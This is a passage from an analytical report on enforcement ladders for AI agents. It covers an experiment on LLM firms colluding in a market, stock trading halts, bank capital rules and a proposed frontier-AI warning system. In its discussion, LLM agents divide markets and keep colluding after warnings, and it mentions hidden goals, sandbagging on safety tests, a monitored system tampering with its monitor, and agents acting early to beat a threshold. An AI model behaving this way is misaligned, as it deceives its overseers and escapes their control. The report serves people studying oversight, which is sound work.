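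Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three regimes. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each agent's prompt contained a ban on collusion, market division and restricting output, and a warning that somebody might be monitoring. In the third, software enforced a *governance graph*, a public file that lists every status a firm can have, the permitted moves between statuses and the consequences of each move.

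The enforcement software had two main parts. The *Oracle* searched the market data for four signs of collusion: outputs that moved in the same direction at the same time, outputs that stayed unusually alike, a single firm dominating a product, and a firm concentrating on one product. It used fixed thresholds and no language model. When the data crossed a threshold, the Oracle opened a case, and a policy in the public file selected a response. The *Controller* then checked that the graph allowed this response, applied it and logged it. It could impose only penalties declared in the file.

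A firm first received a warning, which cost nothing. Fines then took 35, 75 and 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last step was a suspension that set the firm's output to zero for a few rounds. Some penalties expired with time. A firm that improved for two rounds also earned a credit that lowered its fine by one step, but there was no relief while one firm dominated a product.

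The design rests on a condition for deterrence:

*pS* ≥ Δπ

Here *p* is the probability that collusion leads to a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the example, Δπ is $356 a round and the lowest fine on a profit of $1,800 is $630. Collusion therefore stops being profitable once the chance of a fine reaches 56 per cent a round, or 20 per cent with the highest fine.

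### Results

Each run received a tier from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The tier depended on how much more the firms specialised, and how much more one firm dominated each product, than under competition. A complete division of the market counted as tier 4. Each regime had 90 runs.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, mild | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
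| Tier 2, moderate | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| Tier 3, strong | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| Tier 4, severe | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Mean tier** | **3.1** | **3.0** | **1.8** |

The governance graph greatly reduced severe collusion, although no run in any regime reached tier 0. The written prohibition made no reliable difference. The experiment used three models, all smaller and faster versions of their makers' 2025 systems, in six combinations with 15 runs each per regime. The table gives each combination's mean tier without rules, and how far each of the other regimes moved it:

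| Firms run by | Mean tier, no rules | Change with written prohibition | Change with governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | −0.80 | −1.67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | +0.67 | −0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | −0.07 | −0.87 |
| GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.60 | −0.13 | −1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-4 Fast | 3.13 | +0.07 | −1.20 |
| Grok-4 Fast and GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | −0.20 | −1.33 |

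The prohibition seems to have helped with Grok-4 Fast and made matters worse with GPT-5 Mini. The governance graph lowered the tier in all six combinations. Counting each combination as a single observation, which is the cautious approach, gives a p-value of 0.031, the lowest possible in this test with six observations.

Across the 90 runs, the software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and only nine runs had no enforcement. Suspension, the most severe step, was more of a threat than a regular penalty. The software suspended firms 12 times and rejected 244 other requests for suspension because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough.

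### What the firms responded to

It isn't clear which part of the system changed the agents' behaviour. Firms under the governance graph paid fines, but every round they also received a notice with their status, the other firm's status, possible penalties and advice to recover by diversifying across products and avoiding lasting market division. The written prohibition also named market division, but firms under it received no feedback on how they were doing. The paper reports no comparison that separates the fines from the notices, so some of the improvement might come from regular, specific feedback rather than from the fines.

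A firm's status could also differ from what it was paying. In round 25 of one run, a GPT-5 Mini firm's notice listed its penalty rate as 100 per cent of profits, but it had last been fined in round 11. The firm had not yet completed one clean round towards recovery.

Another difficulty is that the tiers measure only market division, which is one form of collusion. In the last column of the worked example, the firms share both products equally and hold back output. Customers pay the same $70 as when the market is fully divided, and each firm still earns more than under competition. But neither firm specialises or dominates, so this cartel would be in tier 0. The Oracle might notice that the outputs were unusually alike, but the experiment's main result would not reflect the collusion. Profits fell by 16 per cent under the governance graph, but fines account for part of that, so the fall doesn't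 show whether the firms colluded in this way.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) makes the more general objection that collusion depends on how firms would react to each other. Two firms may both charge a high price, but they are colluding only if each would punish the other for undercutting. Market data from rounds in which nobody undercuts can't show whether they would punish it.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also don't report measuring the rate of false alarms, though they chose thresholds meant to keep it low. They could have measured it by replacing the agents with simple programs that always choose the competitive output and counting the cases the Oracle opened. Mistaken fines could be large, since each fine is a share of a firm's whole profit. A firm that earned $1,444 by competing honestly would lose about $500 to a mistaken first fine.

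### From collusion to misalignment

The result is good evidence that enforced rules can move profit-seeking agents away from a visible pattern of conduct when the agents know the rules. Much of what people fear from misaligned AI isn't visible in this way. When firms divide a market, the division shows in their outputs, but an agent that deliberately does badly on a safety test may produce the same data as one that tried and failed.

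The fines also reduced the profit that the agents were told to maximise. In *Institutional AI*, the theoretical companion to the experiment, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose governance graphs for the much harder problem of agents that develop goals their developers didn't intend and may conceal them. They argue that the right penalties can make compliance the agent's best choice whatever its internal goals. But to set a large enough penalty, a designer has to know roughly what the agent gains by breaking the rule. In the market experiment, the gain was $356 a round. If an agent has a hidden goal, nobody knows how much it gains, or whether it cares about money at all. Removing its tools would still limit what it could do, but the experiment barely tested this, because the software suspended firms only 12 times.

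### Other tests of penalties

The test closest to a replication had a much weaker result. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a market in which firms set prices instead of outputs, and a language model called the "Warden" decides the fines. The Warden generally had little effect on collusion, and with some instructions to the firms it didn't help at all. Its fines were usually a few per cent of total profit. Collusion in the Cournot example raises a firm's profit by about a quarter, so fines of that size would leave most of that gain. This may explain the weaker result, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it. Profits stayed above the competitive level in both experiments, according to the paper.

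The effect of a fine depends on whether it grows with the offence, as well as on its size. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) draws on a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which fixed fines have no effect on the price that an established cartel eventually charges, because the cartel would pay the same fine for a small overcharge as for a large one. Damages that grow with the overcharge do lower the price. By the same reasoning, if a response ladder penalizes minor and serious breaches equally, an AI agent that has already decided to break a rule has no reason to limit the breach.

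Johnson's penalties were meant to rise from warnings through limits on activity to a ban, with a separate quarantine for agents that were faulty but not malicious. Simulations with 100 agents over 500 rounds did not test these penalties, because no agent broke enough rules within the 50-round window to receive even the mildest one. Removing the penalties altogether changed nothing. The paper nevertheless reports that 3.3 per cent of honest or faulty agents wrongly received a penalty in one scenario and 6.8 per cent in the other, which can't be right if no agent was penalised.

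*Sticky Collusion* comes closest to showing a direct failure. When the experimenters penalized collusion but kept rewarding it, the penalty did not reliably end it. In a separate test where the reward stopped, a notice about the change made little difference to two of the three models. The third, GPT-6-Luna, colluded less in 8 of 15 cases, which could be chance. The agents' private reasoning shows that they had read the notice and kept colluding. Wiping their memories did end the collusion in that test, so a ladder for agents that work together could include a memory reset among its imposed responses. However, if collusion is still rewarded, the agents could learn to collude again, and a reset also erases any useful knowledge they had built up.

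## Trading halts and bank capital rules

Experiments on AI agents are too short to show how people and software adapt to an automatic response over years. Stock exchanges have used automatic responses since 1988, and American bank regulators have used them since the early 1990s. The exchanges have had to reset their thresholds several times, and some banks have failed while their scores were still good.

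### Halting the American stock market

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady argued that markets in a crash stop anyway, through "chaos and system failure", and that it is far better to plan the stop in advance. The exchanges introduced automatic trading halts, or circuit breakers, the following year. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, describes the current rules, under which halts depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, has fallen since the previous day's close.

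| Fall | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading in shares and share options stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | The market closes for the day |

The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3.25 p.m. Software receives a new value of the index every second and starts the halt without human approval. After 15 minutes the exchanges begin to reopen, whether or not prices have recovered, so a false alarm does little harm. Under OpenAI's 2026 procedure for security alerts, staff instead have 30 minutes to show that an alert is false before they pause anything. If a pause does as little harm as a trading halt, it is safer to pause first and investigate afterwards.

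Even this system had a manual step in 2020. The Chicago exchange that trades futures on the index heard about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those gaps.

The original thresholds were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which were 12 and 19 per cent in 1988. As share prices rose, the same falls became smaller percentages. The exchanges raised the lower threshold to 350 points in 1997, but when the Dow first crossed it that October, the fall was only 4.5 per cent. The old 250-point threshold would have been about 3.2 per cent. A limit of ten blocked actions a day for an AI agent would likewise become stricter as the agent took on more work.

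In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10, 20 and 30. These proved too high on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9 per cent and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. The current thresholds, set in 2012, are a compromise between the two experiences. The S&P 500 has since hit the 7 per cent threshold four times, all in March 2020 as the pandemic spread.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point that day | Close |
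|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On 16 March the halt came one second after the market opened, before most of the 500 shares had completed their opening auctions.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market without doing harm, but its evidence doesn't fully support this. It reported that prices became about as steady after the halts as they had been in January 2020, but its detailed analysis showed this only for exchange-traded products, such as index funds. Other prices became only as steady as was typical of that turbulent spring. They might also have settled without a halt.

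### The magnet effect

A trading halt can bring forward the selling it is supposed to interrupt. Traders who need to sell would normally spread their orders over time, but they sell sooner if a halt might stop them from selling later. In *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, Jian, Zhu and colleagues take this theory from a 1994 model by Avanidhar Subrahmanyam.

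Suppose an investor has to sell 100 shares today. Large orders push the price down, so selling *x* shares in one session costs her 0.01*x*² dollars. Selling everything in the morning costs $100, while selling half in the morning and half in the afternoon costs $50. If there is a probability *q* that a halt closes the market for the afternoon, and each unsold share would then cost her $2, her cheapest plan is to sell 100/(2 − *q*) shares in the morning.

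| Chance of a halt | Shares sold in the morning |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 20% | 56 |
| 50% | 67 |
| 80% | 83 |

One investor's order hardly affects the index, but if thousands make the same calculation, their morning sales push the index towards the threshold. A halt then becomes more likely, which gives investors even more reason to sell.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) explains the effect differently. Investors who hold shares during a halt can't respond to news, so fewer of them want to hold shares when a halt is near, and the price falls until someone is willing to take the risk. In the paper's model, as the market approaches the threshold, prices become more volatile, sharp falls become more likely and trading increases. Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, reports that Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in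 S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, because a market that has already fallen by 5 or 6 per cent has usually had bad news, which could cause the same pattern.

### China's four days

China introduced trading halts on 1 January 2016, after its main share index lost 45 per cent in three months of 2015. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, in either direction, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day.

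On Monday 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index was down 5 per cent at 1.12 p.m. and trading halted. Within seven minutes of trading resuming, the fall reached 7 per cent. On Thursday the 5 per cent halt came at 9.42 a.m., and the market closed for the day at 9.58, after about 13 minutes of trading in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the negative effects were bigger than the positive ones, according to the German broadcaster DW. Asia Times reported that the regulator's new head later said the halts would not return for at least a few years.

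The two thresholds were probably too close together. Anyone who still held shares after the 15-minute halt knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. The American halts of October 1997 had a similar flaw. Trading stopped after a fall of 4.5 per cent, resumed, and then closed for the day when the fall reached about 7 per cent. The MWCB Working Group reports that the narrow gap between the thresholds may have added to the selling.

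The thresholds were also tight for such a volatile market. If daily price changes followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.25 per cent, a fall of at least 5 per cent would happen about once in 126 years. With a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent, it would happen about once in 44 trading days. Real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, but the comparison shows how a fall that is very rare in one market can be common in a more volatile one. Hui Chen told Vereckey that thresholds should be wider where ordinary volatility is higher. A designer of a response ladder faces the same problem if one divergence threshold covers both an invoice agent with steady work and a research agent whose work changes every day.

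Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second data on Chinese index futures. As the index fell towards the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, but further falls in general and ordinary volatility did not. They found no such link in a period without the rule, even though the index moved far enough in that period to have triggered a halt. This comparison is stronger evidence than the American data, but the rule lasted only four trading days.

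### Mixed evidence on halts

*A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. A few studies found the opposite, with traders holding back near the limit. Most of the research concerns limits on individual shares or futures, because market-wide halts are rare. Twelve of the 33 studies used only end-of-day prices, which can't show what traders did in the minutes before a limit was reached. Even the two listed studies that examined China's market-wide halts of 2016 with intraday data had conflicting results.

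Researchers also disagree about March 2020. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they approached the threshold. The WFE, the exchanges' international association, found that traders tended to avoid aggressive trading just before the halts, though it has an interest in the answer because its members run the halts. The MWCB Working Group rejected the magnet effect because the index kept falling after trading resumed and then settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. But the theory predicts faster selling before a halt, not a price that stays at the threshold afterwards. On three of the four days, the halt came within six minutes of the opening, which left little earlier trading to study.

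Halts may do some good even if they attract selling. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after the 2020 halts, but that investors bought more of the shares that had fallen furthest. Chen doubts that the halts were needed, because he saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working.

Trading halts became almost routine in South Korea in 2026. The Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when its main index, the Kospi, has been down by more than 8 per cent for a full minute. Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026) reported the eleventh halt in the country's history, and the fifth that year. Financial News' *KOSPI triggers circuit breaker after sharp sell-off in electronics and chip stocks* (2026) reported the seventh of the year, on 13 July. Financial News' *KOSPI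 hit by sell-side circuit breaker* (2026) reported that a milder step, which suspends only sell orders from automated trading programs, had taken effect 18 times that year by then. Most of those falls did not lead to a full halt. The milder step may have helped, or most falls may stop before they reach 8 per cent anyway.

The magnet effect can arise with an AI agent only if the agent knows how close the threshold is and loses something by crossing it. An invoice agent that sees its score is 0.62 and knows it will lose its payment tools at 0.6 has a reason to send every waiting payment now. Hiding the score would remove that reason, but it would also remove the feedback that may have improved the firms' behaviour in the Cournot experiment. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* suggests changing the measurement instead. In its model, a halt that depends on volatility causes a weaker magnet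 effect than one that depends on the price level. Chen also advises regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a definite event, such as the use of a stolen password.

### Prompt corrective action

Trading halts respond within seconds to a public number, while bank capital rules respond over months to a number that the bank calculates and accountants check. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold everything it owned and paid its debts. If a bank has lent $100 and owes $92, it can lose $8 and still repay its depositors in full.

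In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the losses grew. Congress responded in 1991 with prompt corrective action, which limits regulators' freedom to wait. The table gives the current thresholds for common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets.

| Category | Common equity | What the law requires |
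|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 6.5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 4.5% to 6.5% | The bank needs permission to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 4.5% | The bank submits a plan to restore its capital, limits its growth and stops paying dividends |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 3% | Regulators impose at least one stronger measure, such as a forced sale of shares, a merger or new managers |
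| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Regulators put the bank under outside control within 90 days, normally by appointing a receiver to wind it up |

Regulators also check three other ratios, and the worst ratio determines the category. At the final step, regulators must close the bank unless they document why a different course would work better.

This ladder did not protect the deposit insurance fund in the 2008 financial crisis. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that every bank that entered the process because its capital was falling, and then failed after 2007, cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, these losses were about as large as those from banks that failed without going through the process. The main reason is that capital falls late. A bank can make bad loans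 for years before borrowers stop paying, and its managers have some influence over when it records the losses.

Silicon Valley Bank failed before it had triggered even the first step of the ladder. At the end of 2022 its common equity was about 12 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, nearly twice what the top category requires. It had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and their value fell as rates rose. Accounting rules let it record most of them at cost because it intended to keep them until they matured. Its unrecorded losses were about $15 billion, almost as much as its equity of about $16 billion.

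On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew about $42 billion the next day, roughly a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve's own review found that its supervisors had identified some of the weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The rule relied on the wrong number, and the supervisors, who knew more, acted too slowly, so the case doesn't favour discretion over rules.

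The equivalent of bank capital for an AI agent would be a count of confirmed violations. Auditors could check it, but it would rise only after the harm had happened.

### Buffers that banks were reluctant to use

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for national regulators to adopt, added milder, graduated restrictions for banks whose capital ratio is just above the 4.5 per cent minimum. A bank in this range, called the "conservation buffer", may operate normally but can pay out only part of its earnings as dividends, share buybacks and discretionary bonuses.

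| Common equity | Share of earnings the bank may pay out |
|---|---|
| Above 7% | No limit |
| 6.375% to 7% | 60% |
| 5.75% to 6.375% | 40% |
| 5.125% to 5.75% | 20% |
| 4.5% to 5.125% | None |

For example, a bank with common equity of 6.2 per cent and earnings of $1 billion may pay out up to $400 million. This limit affects the owners and managers who control the bank's risks, while customers can still use their accounts. An AI company could similarly bar a team from giving its agent new customers or tools until the agent's scores improve, while still serving existing customers.

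The Basel Committee intended banks to use this buffer in bad times, but few did when regulators in many countries urged them to in March 2020. Research by the Basel Committee and the European Central Bank later found that banks with little room above their buffers lent less than banks with plenty. Managers may have feared the limits on payouts, or investors' reaction to them. The test was incomplete, because government support kept losses lower than many people had expected. Still, the mild first restriction seems to have worked partly as a second minimum, which banks were unwilling to fall below even when regulators wanted them to.

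Operators may similarly keep an AI agent well above the score at which its restrictions start. This is welcome if the aim is caution, but it is a problem if the company wants people to report low scores honestly or if the agent sometimes needs to take unusual steps in an emergency.

### A buffer that officials set

The Basel Committee also created a countercyclical buffer, which regulators raise while lending is booming and release when it contracts. The starting point is the credit-to-GDP gap, the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to national income and that ratio's long-term trend. A gap of 2 percentage points or less indicates no buffer, and a gap of 10 or more indicates a buffer of 2.5 per cent. Between these limits the formula is:

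buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points therefore indicates a buffer of 1.25 per cent. But the formula is only a guide. The national authority also considers other evidence, then sets the buffer and explains its decision publicly, which makes this a clear case of guided discretion.

The decision can differ greatly from the formula's result. In November 2017 the Bank of England raised the British buffer to 1 per cent although the gap was well below zero. It considered the gap misleading because the trend still reflected the lending boom before 2008. An automatic rule would have kept the buffer at zero, leaving the Bank nothing to release when the pandemic arrived in March 2020. The same freedom lets an authority do nothing when the gap is large, if it is willing to defend the choice.

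### Mehta's proposal for frontier AI

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes the Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System (MEWRS), which adapts these rules to developers' internal use of the most capable AI models. "Macro-prudential" regulation is meant to detect risks that build up across a whole sector, not only within one company.

One half of MEWRS is a reporting network. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators report dangerous abilities and security failures to a government coordinator, who passes each report to a specialist group that has already prepared a response. The coordinator can also notice patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two companies' models in one reporting period. Mehta suggests two American agencies as coordinator, but neither has the power to require such reports, so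 MEWRS would begin as a voluntary pilot.

The other half sets safety buffers with three measures. *Effective Compute-at-Risk* (ECAR) estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the amount of computing used to train the model. *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach, each scored from 0 to 1, where 1 is the score of the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the sector.

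*Cumulative Red-Team Hours* (CRTH) adds up the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its flaws:

CRTH = Σ *h* × ι × α

For each group of testers, *h* is the number of hours, ι (iota) is a weight for their independence from the developer and α (alpha) is a weight for their access. α is 0.2 for testers who can only send the model ordinary requests and 1 for those who can examine its internals.

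The *Alignment Robustness Score* (ARS) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely when people try to manipulate it, when conditions change and during long tasks. It is the only one of the three that measures alignment and the only one without a formula.

Mehta works through an invented internal research agent, with illustrative thresholds.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Threshold |
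|---|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.85 × 0.25 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ |
| CRTH | 360 + 196 + 32 | 588 hours | At least 1,000 hours for that tier |
| ARS | Standard tests | 0.62 | At least 0.75 for that tier |

The best estimates of autonomy and reach are 0.7 and 0.15, which would give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵ and keep the agent out of the strictest tier. MEWRS instead uses the top of each uncertainty range. The range for autonomy is wide here because the developer disclosed only some of the agent's tools, so withholding information leads to tighter limits. Few designs for AI agents treat missing information this way, and more should.

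The testers spent 1,680 hours, but most were the developer's own staff, whose independence is scored at only 0.3. Because of the three scores, the agent loses its ability to write to the company's software pipeline and most of its network access. It can't gain users or tools, and it needs an independent evaluation before the coordinator reconsiders its tier. A national AI safety institute could supply the missing 412 weighted hours in 1,030 hours of testing with the limited access in the example, or in 412 hours with full access. A developer that wants the restrictions lifted soon therefore has a reason to give independent testers more access.

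The scale measures autonomy and reach against the leading model, though, so if a competitor released an agent twice as autonomous as any before it, the research agent's autonomy score would halve. Its cautious ECAR would fall to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and the research agent would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta considers it appropriate for the scale to move with the sector, but a fixed scale would be safer.

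### The Capability Surge Index

MEWRS adapts the countercyclical buffer to tighten requirements for the whole sector when AI capabilities advance quickly. Its Capability Surge Index replaces the credit-to-GDP gap. The index combines the recent rate of change in total ECAR at the leading developers with two faster signals: whether models have crossed preset dangerous-capability thresholds, and how quickly scores on standard tests of AI agents are rising. Mehta does not say how to weight the three or which index reading would correspond to which buffer.

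The moving scale causes trouble here too. Suppose three developers have models with equal computing and reach, and autonomy scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.8, for a total of 2.6. If the leader doubles its model's autonomy, the scores become 1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the total falls to 1.8. This part of the index would drop by 31 per cent during a surge that it should detect. The other two signals might rise, but they would have to outweigh this fall.

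MEWRS uses guided discretion to respond to the pace of progress across the sector, although Mehta's abstract says that faster capability scaling "automatically triggers stronger safeguards". According to the body of the paper, the Capability Surge Index, which measures that pace, exists to force a public decision with reasons, "not to automate the decision", and the coordinator keeps the final say. The limits on an individual model follow more directly from its scores, so "automatic" may be accurate for parts of MEWRS. But a government that adopted the scheme because of the abstract would wrongly expect faster progress across the sector to strengthen safeguards without a decision by the coordinator.

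The buffers combine slow and fast measurements. Their basic level follows averages over a few weeks to a few quarters, so there is less to gain from timing a release around a measurement date. If a model crosses a dangerous-capability threshold, MEWRS can tighten its limits without waiting for the average to rise. This combination makes sense because, with a 12-week average alone, a model's score would rise by only 8 per cent if its measured risk doubled this week.

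The reason for relaxing safeguards when progress slows is less clear. Regulators release a bank's buffer in a downturn because the money can absorb losses. Isolating a model from the network creates no such reserve, and a dangerous model doesn't become safer when progress slows. Mehta's main argument for relaxing safeguards is that rules that loosen in quiet periods are more likely to survive politically than rules that only tighten. That may be true, but it supports lighter duties for the sector as a whole, not looser limits on models that are already dangerous.

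### Limits of the analogy with banking

Mehta lists several differences between AI and banking. No accounting rule ties a model's capabilities to figures an auditor could check. Investors and trading partners constantly reassess a bank's risk through prices, but nothing comparable exists for an AI laboratory. AI capabilities change within weeks or months, while credit cycles last years, so regulators have less time to think. And when banks' buffers fail, a central bank can lend them money, but no institution could undo the spread of a misaligned system. Mehta also borrows Basel's defences against banks that understate their risks, and warns that a government could abuse the coordinator's powers.

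Mehta considers the objection that, given these differences, MEWRS might copy the ratios and tiers of bank regulation without the conditions that make them work, and so falsely reassure people. Mehta replies that the proposal borrows the purpose of the banking rules, not their exact form, and that its measures are a starting point for pilot exercises to calibrate or refute.

The reply is a fair argument for a pilot, but the planned exercises wouldn't show whether models with a high ECAR or a low ARS cause more harm. They would simulate events such as theft by an insider and measure how quickly people respond, how long an intruder stays and how good the disclosures are. As with divergence scores, testing the link to harm would take a long comparison of ECAR and ARS with real incidents. Until then, it would be better to use them only to choose which models to inspect more closely.

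Trading halts and capital rules rely on measures that are better defined than misalignment scores. Anyone with the same share prices and the published method can calculate the same index. A capital ratio involves more judgement, but it has a legal definition, auditors check it, and regulators can punish a bank that misstates it. Misalignment has no agreed unit, so the meaning of a threshold of 0.6 depends entirely on the designer's formula, as the shifting target in Sahoo's drone mission showed.

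Exchange rules therefore transfer best to events that people can define and check, such as an agent reaching a forbidden network or spending more than its limit. A short automatic stop suits these cases, with later steps far enough apart that nobody has to rush. The countercyclical buffer is the better model for uncertain scores, because officials must respond publicly to the number but can explain why it is wrong.

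AI developers could also rehearse their responses as the exchanges do, whatever measurement they use. The operators of the systems that distribute market data test the halts four times a year, and every exchange must take part in at least two of the tests. Preparations for a 2019 test revealed that the exchanges had different plans for reopening on the day after a full closure, and they agreed on a common procedure before they needed one. A rehearsal might likewise have revealed the copy that OpenAI missed when it shut down a model family in July 2026.

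## Manipulation of the measurements

Clear definitions and rehearsals make a measurement more reliable, but once the result can trigger a restriction, someone may gain by manipulating it. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when a government relies on it for control. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on it.

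Suppose an invoice agent scores 0.55 and will lose its payment tools unless it reaches 0.6. The team that runs it can retrain it for $200,000, or spend $5,000 arguing for a narrower definition of a violation, under which the same conduct would score 0.65. Before the trigger existed, the team had no reason to care about the definition, and a low score was decent evidence of a problem. Now the team has a reason to choose the cheaper option, and if many teams do so, a score of 0.65 becomes much weaker evidence that an agent behaves well. A manager who saw the score jump overnight might ask why, but the software only checks whether the score has reached 0.6.

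Several kinds of actor can manipulate a measurement, with different motives and means.

| Actor | Possible gain | What the actor can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Avoids the cost of a restriction | Its own estimates, tests and reports |
| Monitored system | Gets whatever its training or task attaches to a good score | Its conduct under observation, or the monitor itself if it can reach it |
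| Outsider | Harms a rival, or profits from the response | The data that the monitor reads |
| Official | Spares or punishes particular companies | The definition, the threshold or the method of counting |

### How banks lowered their risk weights

Banks have the longest record of developers' kind of manipulation. A bank can raise its capital ratio by finding more capital or by reporting less risk, which lowers its risk-weighted assets. Since the late 2000s many large banks have estimated the risk of their loans with their own models, which a supervisor must approve, instead of using the regulator's standard weights. Take a bank with $6 million of capital and $100 million of loans:

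| Method | Risk-weighted assets | Capital ratio | Share of earnings it may pay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard weight of 100% | $100 million | 6% | 40% |
| Own model, weight of 50% | $50 million | 12% | No limit |
| Own model with a 72.5% floor | $72.5 million | 8.3% | No limit |

The loans are equally risky in every row.

Colliard (2015) gives an extreme example of how wrong such a model can be. In August 2007, Goldman Sachs had several consecutive losses of a size that, according to its models, should occur once in 10¹³⁵ years. However, a single bad model could be an honest mistake.

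*The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found a pattern among German banks that is harder to excuse. Germany let banks adopt their own models in stages from 2007, so the researchers could compare loans under the models with loans not yet moved to them. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title, reports that the banks' models predicted default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage point too low. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money, yet had lower risk weights. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk. The underreporting was greatest at the banks that gained most from it, which honest error wouldn't explain.

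The Basel Committee responded in 2017 with an output floor. A bank must count risk-weighted assets of at least 72.5 per cent of what the standard method gives, however low its own models' figure is. This is a minimum, although Mehta describes it as a cap on the models' figure. Euromoney's *Banks breathe a little sigh of relief as Basel III is completed* called the floor perhaps the most contentious part of the package, and disagreement over its level delayed the agreement by a year. The European Union gave final approval to rules that introduced the floor from January 2025. Jones, reporting for Reuters, wrote that the floor was meant to stop big banks from gaming the system at the expense of smaller rivals, which have to use the standard weights.

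The floor reduces but does not eliminate the gain from a model that makes the bank look safer than it is. In the example, the bank's ratio still rises from 6 to 8.3 per cent, which is enough to avoid the limit on payouts.

### Mehta's remedies

Mehta considers gaming the most structurally important way that MEWRS, the proposed warning system for frontier AI, could fail. For example, a developer could lower its Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) by giving its model a low score for autonomy or reach. The proposal adapts three remedies from banking. Standard factor tables would set out how to score autonomy and reach, so that any trained evaluator would get the same result. Developers would disclose both their own ECAR and the standard one. Outside auditors would have the right to check the scores, with penalties for material misreporting.

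Mehta's hypothetical research agent shows how these would work. Its developer's best estimates give an ECAR of 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the 5 × 10²⁵ at which the strictest tier starts. If the standard table gave the more cautious scores in the example, the ECAR would be 6.4 × 10²⁵. Anyone who saw both figures would notice that one is about twice the other, and auditors would know where to start.

Mehta wants the tables to serve as an output floor but doesn't say at what percentage. If a regulator copied Basel's 72.5 per cent, the agent's minimum would be 4.6 × 10²⁵, and the agent would leave the strictest tier even with the floor in force. It would be safer to use the full standard result whenever it is the stricter of the two results.

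A standard table also gives developers a new score to manipulate. If it measured autonomy by the number of tools an agent has, a developer could replace ten narrow tools with one general tool and get a lower score for a more capable agent.

The measure of testing has a similar weakness. Mehta argues that developers can't reduce their obligations by testing less, because fewer red-team hours bring stricter requirements. But a developer could easily pay its own staff to repeat attacks that they already knew would fail, and count all of those hours. The example gives staff hours a weight of 0.3, so with full access to the model, the staff would need about 3,330 hours to reach the required 1,000 weighted hours. Mehta suggests discounting duplicated tests, which would help, although somebody would have to judge which tests were duplicates.

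### How large a penalty has to be

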